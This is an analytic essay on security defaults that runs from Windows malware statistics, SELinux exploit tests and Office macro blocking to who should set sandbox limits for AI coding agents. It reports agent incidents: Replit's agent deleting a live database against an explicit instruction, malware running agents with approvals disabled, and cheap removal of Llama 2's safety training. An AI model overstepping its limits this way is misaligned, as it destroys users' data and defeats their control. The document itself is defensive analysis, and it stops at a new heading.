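In January 2005, Microsoft began distributing a tool through its automatic updates that finds and deletes common malware. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports the results for the first 15 months. SP2 machines made up 89% of the machines the tool cleaned, but they also ran the tool far more often than other machines. After Microsoft adjusted for the number of runs on each version of Windows, SP2's share fell to 3%, while the original XP and Service Pack 1 together accounted for 63%. On average, the tool cleaned machines with those two older versions at about ten times SP2's rate per run.

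Microsoft kept publishing such rates for years. The examples below come from Ghacks' *Microsoft*, BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP* (2014) and Microsoft's *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates*. All the figures are infections per 1,000, although BetaNews mislabels its figures as percentages.

| Period | Older version | Newer version |
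|---|---|---|
| First half of 2012 | XP SP3: 9.5 | 64-bit Windows 7 SP1: 3.1 |
| Last quarter of 2013 | XP: 24.2 | Vista: 32.4; Windows 7: 25.9 |
| Last quarter of 2014 | Vista SP2: 5.2 | Windows 8.1: 1.3 |

Newer versions usually did better, but this doesn't show how much any one default contributed. SP2 included patches and browser changes as well as the firewall. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's 2006 report, acknowledged that he couldn't credit SP2 alone for its low rate. SP2 prompted users to turn on automatic updates, and he thought these users were also less likely to open risky attachments or visit dangerous sites.

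A computer's age also affects infection rates, because an old computer may have carried the same infection for years, while a new one starts clean. In 2012, 64-bit copies of Windows 7 had lower infection rates than 32-bit copies, though both had the firewall on by default. The ban on kernel patching in 64-bit Windows may explain some of the difference, but 64-bit machines also tended to be newer.

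Even after Microsoft's adjustment, infection rates make well-kept computers look safer than neglected ones with the same number of infections. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report 7* defines the rate as computers cleaned per thousand runs of the removal tool. Suppose two computers each pick up one infection in a year, but one owner runs the tool every month and the other runs it once. The first computer has one infection in twelve runs and the second has one in one, so their rates differ twelvefold.

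The reversal in late 2013 came from a malware family called Rotbrow. Its program, Browser Protector, had existed since at least 2011 without doing anything malicious, so many security companies' products did not block it. The rate jumped once Microsoft's tool began removing it. TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP* quotes Microsoft as saying the rise did not indicate how secure the operating systems were, because deception can trick anyone. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies when the rate falls, yet a year later Microsoft cited low rates as a sign that its newer versions were performing better.

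The way Blaster spread is better evidence for the firewall. The worm had to open a connection to its victim, and the firewall blocked such connections. This is strong reason to believe the default stopped worms of this kind, though it did nothing about harmful email attachments. It also did not reach every machine. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reported that Microsoft's tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day.

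### Running known attacks against SELinux

A tester can avoid most of these problems by running the same attack against a system with the protection in place and seeing where the attack fails. Smalley and Craig did this with their version of Android. They wrote its SELinux policy before they read about any of the attacks, so they couldn't tailor the rules to them. They then tried seven published exploits, all meant to give an ordinary app or user full control as root.

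GingerBreak, which criminals had already built into malware, attacked the service that mounts storage. This service ran as root and failed to check who was sending it messages. Whenever SELinux stopped the exploit, Smalley and Craig assumed that a cleverer attacker might get past that point, allowed the step and carried on:

1. The exploit tried to read information about the service. SELinux refused, and the exploit failed.
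2. With that step allowed, it tried to open the channel for sending the service a message. SELinux refused, so the exploit couldn't reach the flaw.
3. With the channel open, the message got through, and the service tried to start the attacker's program. SELinux refused again.
4. With the program running, it tried to create a file that would hand out root access. SELinux refused this too.
5. With the file in place, the attacker finally got a shell running as root. SELinux still gave that shell only the permissions of an ordinary one.

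This procedure is much more informative than a simple pass, because it shows how many separate limits an attacker would have to defeat.

SELinux blocked two of the other exploits, Exploid and KillingInTheNameOf, outright. Two more, Zimperlich and RageAgainstTheCage, obtained the root identity but none of its privileges. Another, psneuter, tampered with the system's settings, but SELinux confined the shell it gained.

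The seventh, Mempodroid, took over a program that lets developers debug their apps. The original policy confined the exploit but also stopped the program from doing its job. Smalley and Craig then changed the program and wrote rules for it, after which the exploit failed completely. One of the seven results therefore depends partly on rules they wrote after seeing the attack. The case also shows why a test should count the legitimate functions a policy breaks as well as the attacks it blocks.

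These tests measured whether attacks succeed, but they don't show how many phone owners SELinux saved from harm. They also used a stricter policy than the one Google first shipped. However, *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* (Smalley, 2014) gives an example from a released version. Since 2010, the storage service had contained another flaw that could give an attacker root access. SELinux in Android 4.4 prevented anyone from exploiting it before Google fixed the flaw in version 4.4.3.

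### Office macros and displacement

A default can succeed against one method of attack and still leave people facing others. This is called displacement, and Microsoft's block on Office macros is a well-documented example.

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Criminals had used harmful macros since the 1990s. By 2022, Office was disabling macros in downloaded documents until the user clicked "Enable Content", so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet and remove the "Enable Content" button for them. Users who trusted a file would have to open its properties and tick "Unblock" to run its macros.

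The change reached preview users in April and the main update channel in June. In early July, a customer, Vince Hardwick, tried to reproduce the new warning and found that it no longer appeared. The Hacker News (2022) quotes a Microsoft employee who confirmed that the company had begun a rollback because of feedback and apologized for starting it before telling anyone.

Many users had complained that the workarounds were cumbersome, and one predicted that small and mid-sized businesses wouldn't cope. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022) also reports a complaint about the rollback. Hardwick's company had just paid for a certificate to sign its macros so that they would keep working, and that effort now looked wasted. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher who had blamed macros for about a quarter of ransomware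 break-ins, was dismayed. Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July, and it reached the slowest business channel in January 2023, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

Attackers had already begun to move away from macros. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. The number that used shortcuts rose by 1,675%, presumably from a small base.

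Containers such as disk images attracted attackers because they could get a document past the block. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office checked for that mark. When someone downloaded a disk image, Windows marked the image but not the document inside it, so Office treated the document as local.

Proofpoint's data end before Microsoft resumed the block, and the main channel had received it only that June. Most of the fall therefore happened while most copies of Office still ran a macro after one click. Attackers seem to have responded largely to Microsoft's announcements, including one in October 2021 about an older type of Excel macro. A count of blocked macros would have missed this effect, because attackers who stop using macros leave none to block. Proofpoint warns that a single large criminal group can move the totals.

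Attackers then changed methods several more times. In November 2022, Microsoft fixed the flaw that left files inside disk images unmarked. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* reports that the use of disk images soon declined and that attacks using files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, rose sharply in January 2023. IBM saw very few OneNote attacks after March and credits Microsoft's steps to block dangerous files inside OneNote documents, though it dates those steps to April. By then, according to Cybersecurity Dive, macros barely appeared in researchers' data.

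From November 2024, a technique called ClickFix spread quickly. A fake error message or a fake CAPTCHA tells the victim to copy a command and paste it into Windows, which then downloads malware. Office has no attachment to check, because the victim runs the command directly. Microsoft (2025) found ClickFix behind 47% of the attacks in notifications from its Defender Experts service, ahead of ordinary phishing at 35%. These are shares of the attacks one service detected among its customers, so they don't show whether the total number of attacks rose or fell.

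ClickFix attacks kept changing in 2026. Attackers began sending victims to Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog, according to CSO Online's *ClickFix attackers using new tactic to evade detection, says Microsoft* (2026). In August, Microsoft (2026) described a ClickFix campaign on macOS. In its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) still lists such attacks as effective and advises organisations to report how much they have reduced their exposure instead of how many patches they have installed.

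Blocking macros probably reduced harm overall, but none of these figures proves it, because they count campaigns or shares of attacks, not victims. It is also unclear how much ClickFix activity was displaced from macros, since ClickFix became common more than two years after the block. Still, the block took away a cheap method that had worked for decades. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that a year later criminals had no single reliable replacement and were constantly experimenting, which must have taken time and money.

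Some simple arithmetic shows how displacement can hide behind a good result. Suppose that one method causes a share *s* of all harm and that a default stops a fraction *b* of it. Attackers retry a fraction *d* of the stopped attacks by other methods, which are *r* times as harmful on average. Total harm then falls by

*s* × *b* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If *s* is 40%, *b* is 90%, *d* is 80% and *r* is 50%, total harm falls by only about 22%, even though a vendor could truthfully announce a 90% reduction in attacks by the blocked method.

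The same displacement could happen with agents. As harness makers get better at stopping hostile instructions in web pages, attackers will have more reason to persuade users to paste the instructions in themselves, as an employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### What agent incidents can show

Nobody publishes an infection rate for AI agents. There are only individual cases, and they are useful mainly for showing which default was in force when something went wrong.

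| Case | Default in force | Default that would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database (July 2025) | The agent could change the live database; a freeze on changes existed only as an instruction | A separate development database, with no access to the live one |
| Poisoned copies of Nx, a software-building tool, used installed agents to look for secrets (August 2025) | Agents asked for approval, but the malware started them with flags that turned this off | Confined installation scripts, with credentials out of reach |
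| Claude Cowork's file-upload flaw | Connections to approved addresses only | A check that each request carries the session's own token |
| OpenAI's internal agents compromised systems at Hugging Face | No direct internet access, but a shared service for fetching packages | A package service that passes on only approved downloads |

In the Replit case, the agent ignored an instruction from the software investor Jason Lemkin not to change anything. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This was better than giving the agent a sterner instruction, since it had already ignored Lemkin's.

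The Nx case supports agent sandboxes less than it appears to. The poisoned package ran with the user's full access and was collecting credentials on its own, so banning the flags would have blocked only one of its ways of getting them.

The last column of the table relies on hindsight. Naming a default that stops an attack is easy once everyone understands the attack. Smalley and Craig's test was more convincing because they wrote their rules first.

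Existing reporting systems don't provide the data needed to measure whether a default reduced harm. The public AI Incident Database depends heavily on news stories, so it over-represents dramatic cases. The CVE catalogue lists software flaws whether or not anyone ever exploited them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but a deleted database or a stolen key would normally fall far below its threshold.

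Harness makers know how many sessions their users run, so they could regularly publish the number of serious incidents per 10,000 sessions for each permission mode, counting all sessions. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode was a start, though it covered only flagged sessions.

### A fair test of a new default

Microsoft could have measured SP2's effect by sending it to a random tenth of home computers a few months early and comparing them with the rest. Office's macro block did arrive in stages, but customers choose their own update channel, and those who choose early updates differ from those who wait. A harness maker that wants to turn on a sandbox by default can run a better test:

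1. Before the test starts, the maker fixes the sandbox's policy, the definition of serious harm and the length of the test.
2. It assigns users at random to the old default or the new one. Colleagues who share projects go into the same group, because they also share settings.
3. It runs the sandbox in permissive mode for the old-default group, to log what the new default would have blocked.
4. It measures how many tasks users complete, how many users switch the sandbox off, and how much serious harm occurs by any method.
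5. It compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who switched the sandbox off.

The last step prevents the common mistake of leaving out users who switch the sandbox off. For example, a sandbox might halve harm for the people who keep it on, while 10% of users switch it off. If those users do unusually risky work and would have suffered 40% of all harm without the sandbox, total harm falls by only 30%. A maker that left them out would report a 50% reduction. If the maker can detect that people have moved to another product, it should count them as having switched the sandbox off.

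The maker has to detect harm in the same way in both groups, so it can't rely on the sandbox's log. With users' consent, it could plant fake credentials that give no access and set off an alarm if anyone tries them. It could also count how often people restore lost files from backups. Whoever decides whether a case is serious shouldn't know which group it came from.

When serious harm is rare, a test can be large enough to show that a sandbox hinders users but far too small to show that it protects them. Suppose that users complete 80% of tasks under the old default, and the maker wants to detect a fall to 78%. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it needs about 6,500 independent tasks in each group. If one user in 1,000 suffers serious harm during the test, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 47,000 users in each group.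 If the rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 470,000.

A smaller maker can add planted attacks, fixing the policy first and continuing after each block, as Smalley and Craig did. These attacks need to include a user who pastes in hostile instructions, an approved address that the attacker also uses, and a harmful installation script.

Comparing random groups of users doesn't fully show how attackers respond to a new default. During a small trial, attackers have no reason to change their methods, so the default may appear to reduce harm more than it will after release. Once most users have it, attackers may abandon a method, which also protects people still on the old default and makes the difference between the groups smaller than the default's full benefit. The maker should keep a small random group on the old default for a few months after release and meanwhile track total harm among all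 its users. People in that group should be free to turn the sandbox on, and the maker should end the comparison early if they are clearly suffering more harm.

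## Deciding which defaults labs, harness makers and operating-system vendors should set

A trial can show that a default reduces harm, but somebody has to choose the default first, and labs, harness makers and operating-system vendors can each easily leave that to the others. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Windows had no built-in sandbox that suited a coding agent, and OpenAI had not yet made its own. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users could either approve nearly every command or let the agent run all of them without restrictions.

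### Four tests for giving a party a default

A party is a good choice to set a default if it meets four conditions:

1. It can enforce the limit, or can have somebody else enforce it.
2. It knows enough about the task to tell ordinary work from harm.
3. It bears the cost of its mistakes, both when the default lets harm through and when it blocks useful work.
4. Users can replace it if it abuses the role.

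The last condition matters because a company that limits what agents can do also gains power over its competitors. A programmer can try another harness in an afternoon, but leaving Windows or macOS may mean giving up software collected over years.

| Party | Can enforce it? | Knows the task? | Bears the cost of error? | Can users replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system vendor | Yes, for every program | Hardly | Little | With great difficulty |
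| Harness maker | Yes, with the operating system's help | Yes | Partly, through lost customers | Usually |
| Model lab | No; it can only make harm less likely | It knows the conversation but little about the machine | Partly, through its reputation | Yes, if the harness accepts other models |
| Administrator | Yes, for products that support it | Knows the organisation's rules but not each task | Yes, on the organisation's behalf | Not by employees |
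| User | Only with tools that others supply | Yes, but may not understand the commands | Yes, except for harm to other people | Not applicable |

Nobody passes all four, so the choice depends on which failure matters most for a particular default.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers have a similar problem when several people could have prevented an accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". A saw manufacturer, for example, can usually fit a blade guard for less than buyers would spend making their own.

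Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, made the idea easier to apply. A court only has to decide which party was best placed to weigh the precaution against the harm and act on the result, rather than work out for itself which precaution was worth taking.

To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 programmers use the same harness and together lose $100,000 a year to agents that leak private keys.

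| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Cost of blocked work | Remaining theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each user spends half an hour writing a rule | $300,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $335,000 |
| The operating-system vendor closes the key folder to all programs | $5,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $215,000 |
| The harness maker closes it to the agent's commands | $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
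| The harness maker does so with a container that the vendor supplies | $8,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $43,000 |

The operating-system vendor's own rule prevents the most key theft, but it also blocks backup tools and other programs that need the keys. The least disruptive arrangement is for the vendor to enforce a rule that the harness maker chooses.

Calabresi's approach adds to the four tests by counting blocked work as a loss, so the safest default isn't automatically the best. It also distinguishes the party that could prevent the harm from the party that suffers it. In the example, the harness maker pays for the precaution but its users get the benefit, so the maker may not bother. Calabresi would make the cheapest avoider pay for the harm. His approach doesn't address the fourth test, though, because a company may be able to prevent harm cheaply and still use that position against its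 competitors.

### The case for the operating-system vendor

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on agents should hold whichever harness or model is running.
2. A harness maker's rules cover only its own product, and a lab's training covers only its own models.
3. The operating system can check every program's access to files and the network.
4. The operating-system vendor should therefore set the limit.

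The premises are roughly right, but they only show that the operating system should enforce the limit. The conclusion follows only if whoever enforces a limit should also choose it, and HYDRA's designers had good reasons to separate those jobs in 1974.

OpenAI's experience on Windows shows what can go wrong when a vendor has to guess what a program will need. Wiesen considered three existing Windows tools for sandboxing Codex. AppContainer is a strong sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, compilers, package managers and whatever else a task requires. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without access to the user's real project and tools, and it isn't included in Windows Home. Integrity labels, which assign a trust level to each program or file, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program, not only Codex.

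The first sandbox OpenAI built itself needed no administrator rights, but it couldn't reliably block network access. It pointed common tools at a dead address, and any program could get around this by opening its own connection. OpenAI therefore redesigned the sandbox to run commands under separate Windows accounts whose network access the firewall can block. This requires the user to grant administrator rights once, during setup.

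Applying limits to every agent is also harder than the argument makes it seem. An operating system can recognise well-known agents by name, but a script that calls a model differs little from any other script. If a limit covers only programs whose makers declare them to be agents, a careless maker can avoid it by declaring nothing, but extending the limit to all programs breaks desktop software that was written without such limits.

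The vendor's defenders can reply that some limits require almost no knowledge of the task. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, has asked for one such limit because assistants built into phones and computers can read the screen, including messages that Signal has already decrypted. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced that Signal would prevent screenshots on iOS 27 and block screen capture on Android when it detects an assistant attempting it. EFF welcomed the decision to turn this protection on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

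Signal's block is clumsy because Signal doesn't control the operating system. iPhone users can't take their own screenshots of the app unless they turn the protection off. The block can't stop an assistant from finding Signal's data among the device's files, and Signal can't yet offer it on macOS. Apple could exclude its assistant from Signal without affecting anybody's screenshots, so it could prevent this harm with much less disruption than Signal can.

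Whittaker, Signal's president, asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for an easy way to block AI access to an app, including through files and notifications, and for proper documentation of what their agents do. She reports that Google and Apple are discussing this with Signal. But an assistant becomes more useful as it reads more apps, so the companies best placed to provide this limit also have a reason to delay it. This incentive is separate from the one to block competitors, and treating all agents equally wouldn't remove it.

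### The case for the harness maker

The harness maker knows which tools its agent has, which folder the user opened and what the user asked for. This information helps people judge the agent's actions. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, for example, ordinary security software can report that a program changed a file or tried to open a connection. Staff then check Codex's own logs to find the request behind the action and decide whether it was normal work, a harmless mistake or something serious (OpenAI, 2026).

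A harness maker can also have the operating system enforce the rules it chooses, and dissatisfied users can leave, so it does well on three of the tests. It does less well on the harm from errors, because it competes on convenience. Users notice every blocked command but not the thefts a limit prevented, so a maker that tightens its default risks losing them to one that doesn't.

Competition can also favour strong defaults. A sandbox can replace approval prompts, which makes a product more pleasant to use as well as safer, and OpenAI promotes its sandbox partly as a way to reduce approval fatigue. This probably helps explain why OpenAI built such an elaborate one for Windows.

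The pressure is worse when customers notice only the inconvenience of a limit. By default, Codex and Claude Code can read files almost anywhere on the computer. If Codex's maker blocked access to more folders, some builds would fail and few customers would notice any benefit. Harness makers are therefore most likely to neglect limits on reading credentials, so somebody else should set a minimum for those limits.

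Anyone can publish a harness, but few projects have OpenAI's engineering resources. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code may be able to interfere with the file-access controls. A small maker may know which limit its agent needs but be unable to build it. That is a good reason for operating-system vendors to supply ready-made containers.

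### The case for the model lab

A lab's training shapes its model's behavior wherever the model runs, including in a harness whose maker set no limits. Training can also reduce harms that no file or network rule describes. A lab can also withhold a model from general release, a decision that no harness maker or operating-system vendor could make for every possible user. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

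But training can't guarantee a limit, and a lab loses control of an open-weight model because anyone can download and change its trained parameters. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 while keeping its general abilities. They tested whether the model would refuse harmful requests. They didn't test its resistance to prompt injection, but further training can alter that too. The lab can't recall or update the altered copies.

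A lab also doesn't know which folder holds a particular company's customer records. It could train a model to be cautious with all files that look sensitive, but the model would then hesitate to edit many files that the user wants changed.

Because of these objections, a limit that has to hold can't depend on the lab. The lab's defaults are still useful, since most people use models as supplied. An agent that stops and reports when it lacks permission will cause fewer accidents in every harness, and only the lab can produce that behavior across all of them. The harness and the operating system still protect someone who downloads an altered copy of the model, provided that their limits don't depend on the model behaving well.

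### Should administrators or users decide?

Another view is that the computer's owner should decide, because the owner has the files and bears most of the risk. Organisations with a security team can do this well. At OpenAI, for example, administrators require staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox. They allow connections to expected addresses, block some others, and make Codex ask about unfamiliar ones. Staff can't override these requirements.

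Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary when users lack the expertise to judge exceptions, but on a family laptop the administrator and the inexpert user are the same person. In Yan's experiment, people who could write their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working.

The owner doesn't bear all the risk, either. As Whittaker points out, an assistant that reads a Signal conversation exposes everyone in it, even though only one of them agreed to use the assistant. An agent on an employee's laptop can damage systems that belong to customers.

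Owners should be able to change most defaults. But a company still has to choose the initial settings, because they apply to anyone who hasn't made a choice.

### Dividing the defaults

The parties can share control by giving the agent only the access that all of them allow. If *H* is what the harness maker requests for a task, *C* is what the administrator permits and *V* is what the operating-system vendor permits, the agent's access is

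*H* ∩ *C* ∩ *V*

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Nobody can widen a limit that another party has set, so a careless harness maker can't undo an administrator's rule. Microsoft Execution Containers already combine *H* and *C* this way for agents that use them.

The drawback is that every party's mistakes also take effect. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of accesses, independently of the others, the agent loses almost 3% of them. Sharing control can also make everyone less careful, because each party may assume another has already set the limit. Each default therefore needs one party clearly responsible for it.

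| Default | Who should set it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A contained agent can't change its own limits or the system's security settings | Operating-system vendor | Operating system |
| Agents can't read apps whose developers have marked them as sensitive | Operating-system vendor, using the developers' marks | Operating system |
| Containers for agents start without access to well-known credential folders | Operating-system vendor | Operating system, unless the harness requests an exception |
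| Which folders an agent may change and which addresses it may contact | Harness maker | Operating system |
| When the agent asks the user | Harness maker | Harness |
| The model stops when it lacks permission and distrusts instructions in files and web pages | Model lab | Nobody can guarantee it |
| The most access that any agent may have on an organisation's computers | Administrator | Operating system, for products that support it |

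The rule about credential folders is meant to correct the harness makers' weakest incentive. The maker of an agent that manages cloud servers could still request the folder the agent needs, but would have to do so deliberately, and an administrator could see the request. The vendor's list would miss some places where programs keep keys, but it would protect the common ones, and the vendor could maintain it without knowing anything about the user's task.

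A developer who closes a sensitive app to agents could also prevent a blind person from having an assistant read messages aloud. A reasonable exception would let the user open one app to one chosen assistant. The exception should be that narrow because accessibility settings give agents very broad access. Whittaker complains that some third-party agents, including Meta's Muse, ask for access through these settings, which are meant for disabled people.

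Signal's representatives have proposed two versions of this default. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker want developers to be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out unless somebody allows them in. In the talk itself, as transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, they proposed that agents should inspect only apps whose developers have explicitly agreed. This stricter version would protect apps whose developers never heard about the change. It would also shut assistants out of thousands of harmless, unmaintained apps, giving users more reason to want the whole rule removed. Letting developers mark sensitive apps is therefore the safer place to start.

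### What companies and researchers propose

Microsoft's principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" leaves open who should be. *Microsoft Execution Containers* says that the developer or the organisation defines the boundary and something independent of the agent enforces it. Microsoft therefore handles enforcement, while developers and organisations set most of the policy.

For its own agents, Microsoft also chooses the policy. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that Copilot Actions, which lets Copilot work in a user's apps and files, is off by default and runs under a separate account. Its workspace uses boundaries that Microsoft promises to defend, a stronger commitment than it made for the preview of its containers. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes moving control out of the model and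 into the software around it for another agent, which helps run cloud services.

Anthropic advises containing the environment first and steering the model second. It wants the protections to overlap, and it expects to rely more on the model where containment isn't available. OpenAI similarly tells users that they are relying on enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions. Both companies sell models, so their admission that a model's good behaviour isn't enough is more persuasive than the same claim from a company that sells containers.

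Apple keeps more of the decision for itself. Apps offer actions to Siri through App Intents. According to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, the operating system assesses the risk of each action and decides when to ask for confirmation or require the user to unlock the device. Developers can also configure these checks for their own apps. Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, summarises the approach as fixed guardrails first, reinforced by probabilistic ones. This suits an assistant that calls published actions, because Apple can attach a check to each one, but a coding agent that writes its own scripts has no such list of actions.

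Google also combines fixed rules with model-based defences. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), Díaz, Kern and Olive set out three principles: an agent should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. On Android, app developers choose which actions to offer through AppFunctions. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents, Siri AI* (2026) describes this as similar to Apple's approach.

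Academic proposals concentrate on enforcement. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness's core to an operating system's kernel. They say the core should keep its rules intact even if an attacker fully controls the model. Adam and colleagues limit each tool call separately, but they assume that the application, the user or another model has already supplied a policy. Their design would work just as well for a policy that favours the vendor as for one that protects the user.

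The companies and researchers therefore largely agree that something outside the model must enforce the important limits. They disagree about who may write those limits, and each company tends to keep control of the layer it sells.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, settles part of the question by requiring manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a product made to order. The duty covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so it applies to operating systems and to commercial harnesses that users install.

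Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Under the Act as adopted, the duty to ship secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027. That duty covers products already on the market by then only if their makers substantially modify them later, and an update that only fixes security flaws generally doesn't count. A manufacturer that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

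The Act treats open-source harnesses differently depending on whether somebody makes money from them:

- If volunteers publish a harness and nobody monetises it, the manufacturer's duties don't apply.
- If a foundation or similar body provides lasting support for open-source software that businesses use, it may count as a "steward". It must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but it doesn't have the full duty to ship secure defaults and can't be fined.
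- If a company uses a free harness to sell another service, the Act can treat the harness as commercial. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI but sells access to the models behind it, so Codex CLI probably falls under the full duties.
- If a company builds a paid product from a volunteer project, it becomes responsible for the whole product.

A model that people use only through a website or a programming interface is generally a service, outside the Act. It can still fall under the Act as part of an installed product if the product's manufacturer designed the remote service, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Claude Code needs Anthropic's models to work, so they probably count as part of the product. If a user connects OpenClaw to an unrelated company's model, that model probably doesn't count as part of OpenClaw. It is less clear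 how the Act treats downloadable model weights, because it defines software in terms of computer code.

For each default, the Act identifies a responsible manufacturer but leaves the setting largely open. It doesn't say whether a secure agent must have a sandbox or keep away from private keys. Manufacturers have to assess their products' risks and choose protections to match. A harness maker could argue that approval prompts are enough, but this would be hard to defend given the evidence that tired users approve dangerous commands.

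Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, governs when companies must pay for harm caused by defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as a service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can take security requirements into account when deciding whether a product was defective.

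This moves some losses to the companies that can prevent them, as Calabresi recommended. But the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only if nobody used the data professionally. A family that loses its photographs to an agent may have a claim, while a company that loses its database has to rely on its contract or other law. Harness makers that sell mostly to programmers will therefore face less pressure from the directive than their products' risks would justify.

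### Official guidance on agents

Government security agencies mostly give advice on agents instead of setting rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It recommends that they design systems assuming some attacks will succeed, and use non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do. For example, an agent shouldn't have access to privileged tools while it reads an outsider's email. Only the harness maker can apply that restriction well, because the operating system doesn't track whose text the model is reading.

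Six national agencies have also published joint guidance on adopting agents. Australia's cyber security centre led the work, and the US agency CISA and Britain's centre took part. Anthropic recommends the guidance for the parts of agent security that containment doesn't cover, such as governance and monitoring.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to restrict the environments they run in. NIST announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and decide what each one may do.

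The identity project affects who can set a default, because administrators and operating systems can restrict an agent more easily if it has its own identity, such as a separate Windows account. Anthropic expects agents to use a mixture of their own identity and the user's, because an agent that works on someone's behalf still needs some of that person's permissions.

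## Setting the defaults for three agents: a worked example

A company usually has an administrator who can write rules for its agents, but a family has nobody in that role. Someone who runs an open-source harness at home may have to be the harness maker, administrator and user at once. So the same kind of access can need a different default, or a different person to set it, depending on where the agent runs.

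This example covers Claude Code on company laptops, Claude Cowork on a home computer, and an open-source harness running an open-weight model on Linux. The defaults in the tables are recommendations, and they are often stricter than the ones the products ship with. "No party today" means that nobody can currently enforce that default.

### How much a fixed limit adds to prompts

Each row of the tables involves a choice between asking the user and setting a fixed limit. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose people run an agent for 1,000 sessions with 20 approval prompts in each, and 20 of those 20,000 requests are harmful. If people approve harmful requests at the 93% rate at which Claude Code's users approved requests in general, they will let through about 19 of the 20.

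If a fixed limit blocks 16 of the 20 harmful requests and prompts cover the remaining four, about four go through. The table also shows what happens if people refuse half of the harmful requests they see, and if a tenth of users turn the limit off but keep the prompts.

| Harmful requests that go through, out of 20 | Prompts only | Limit and prompts | Limit and prompts, with a tenth of users turning the limit off |
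|---|---|---|---|
| People approve 93% of harmful requests | 18.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| People approve 50% of harmful requests | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If *H* is the number of harmful requests, *a* the share that people approve, *c* the share that the limit can block and *q* the share of users who turn it off, the number that go through is

*H* × *a* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *q*))

The approval rate affects the total in every column, but not the share of harm the limit prevents. With these numbers, the limit prevents 80% of the harm whether people are careless or fairly careful, and 72% if a tenth of them turn it off.

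The most important assumption is *c*, the share of harmful requests that the limit can block. If the limit could block only 4 of the 20 harmful requests, about 15 would go through even if everyone left it on. Prompts alone would do as well as the original limit only if people refused about 81% of harmful requests, and Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6%.

The calculation also assumes that people who turn the limit off receive harmful requests no more often than other users. If that tenth of users received 8 of the 20 harmful requests, about 10 would go through instead of 5. The calculation doesn't count the losses from blocked work either.

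### Claude Code on company laptops

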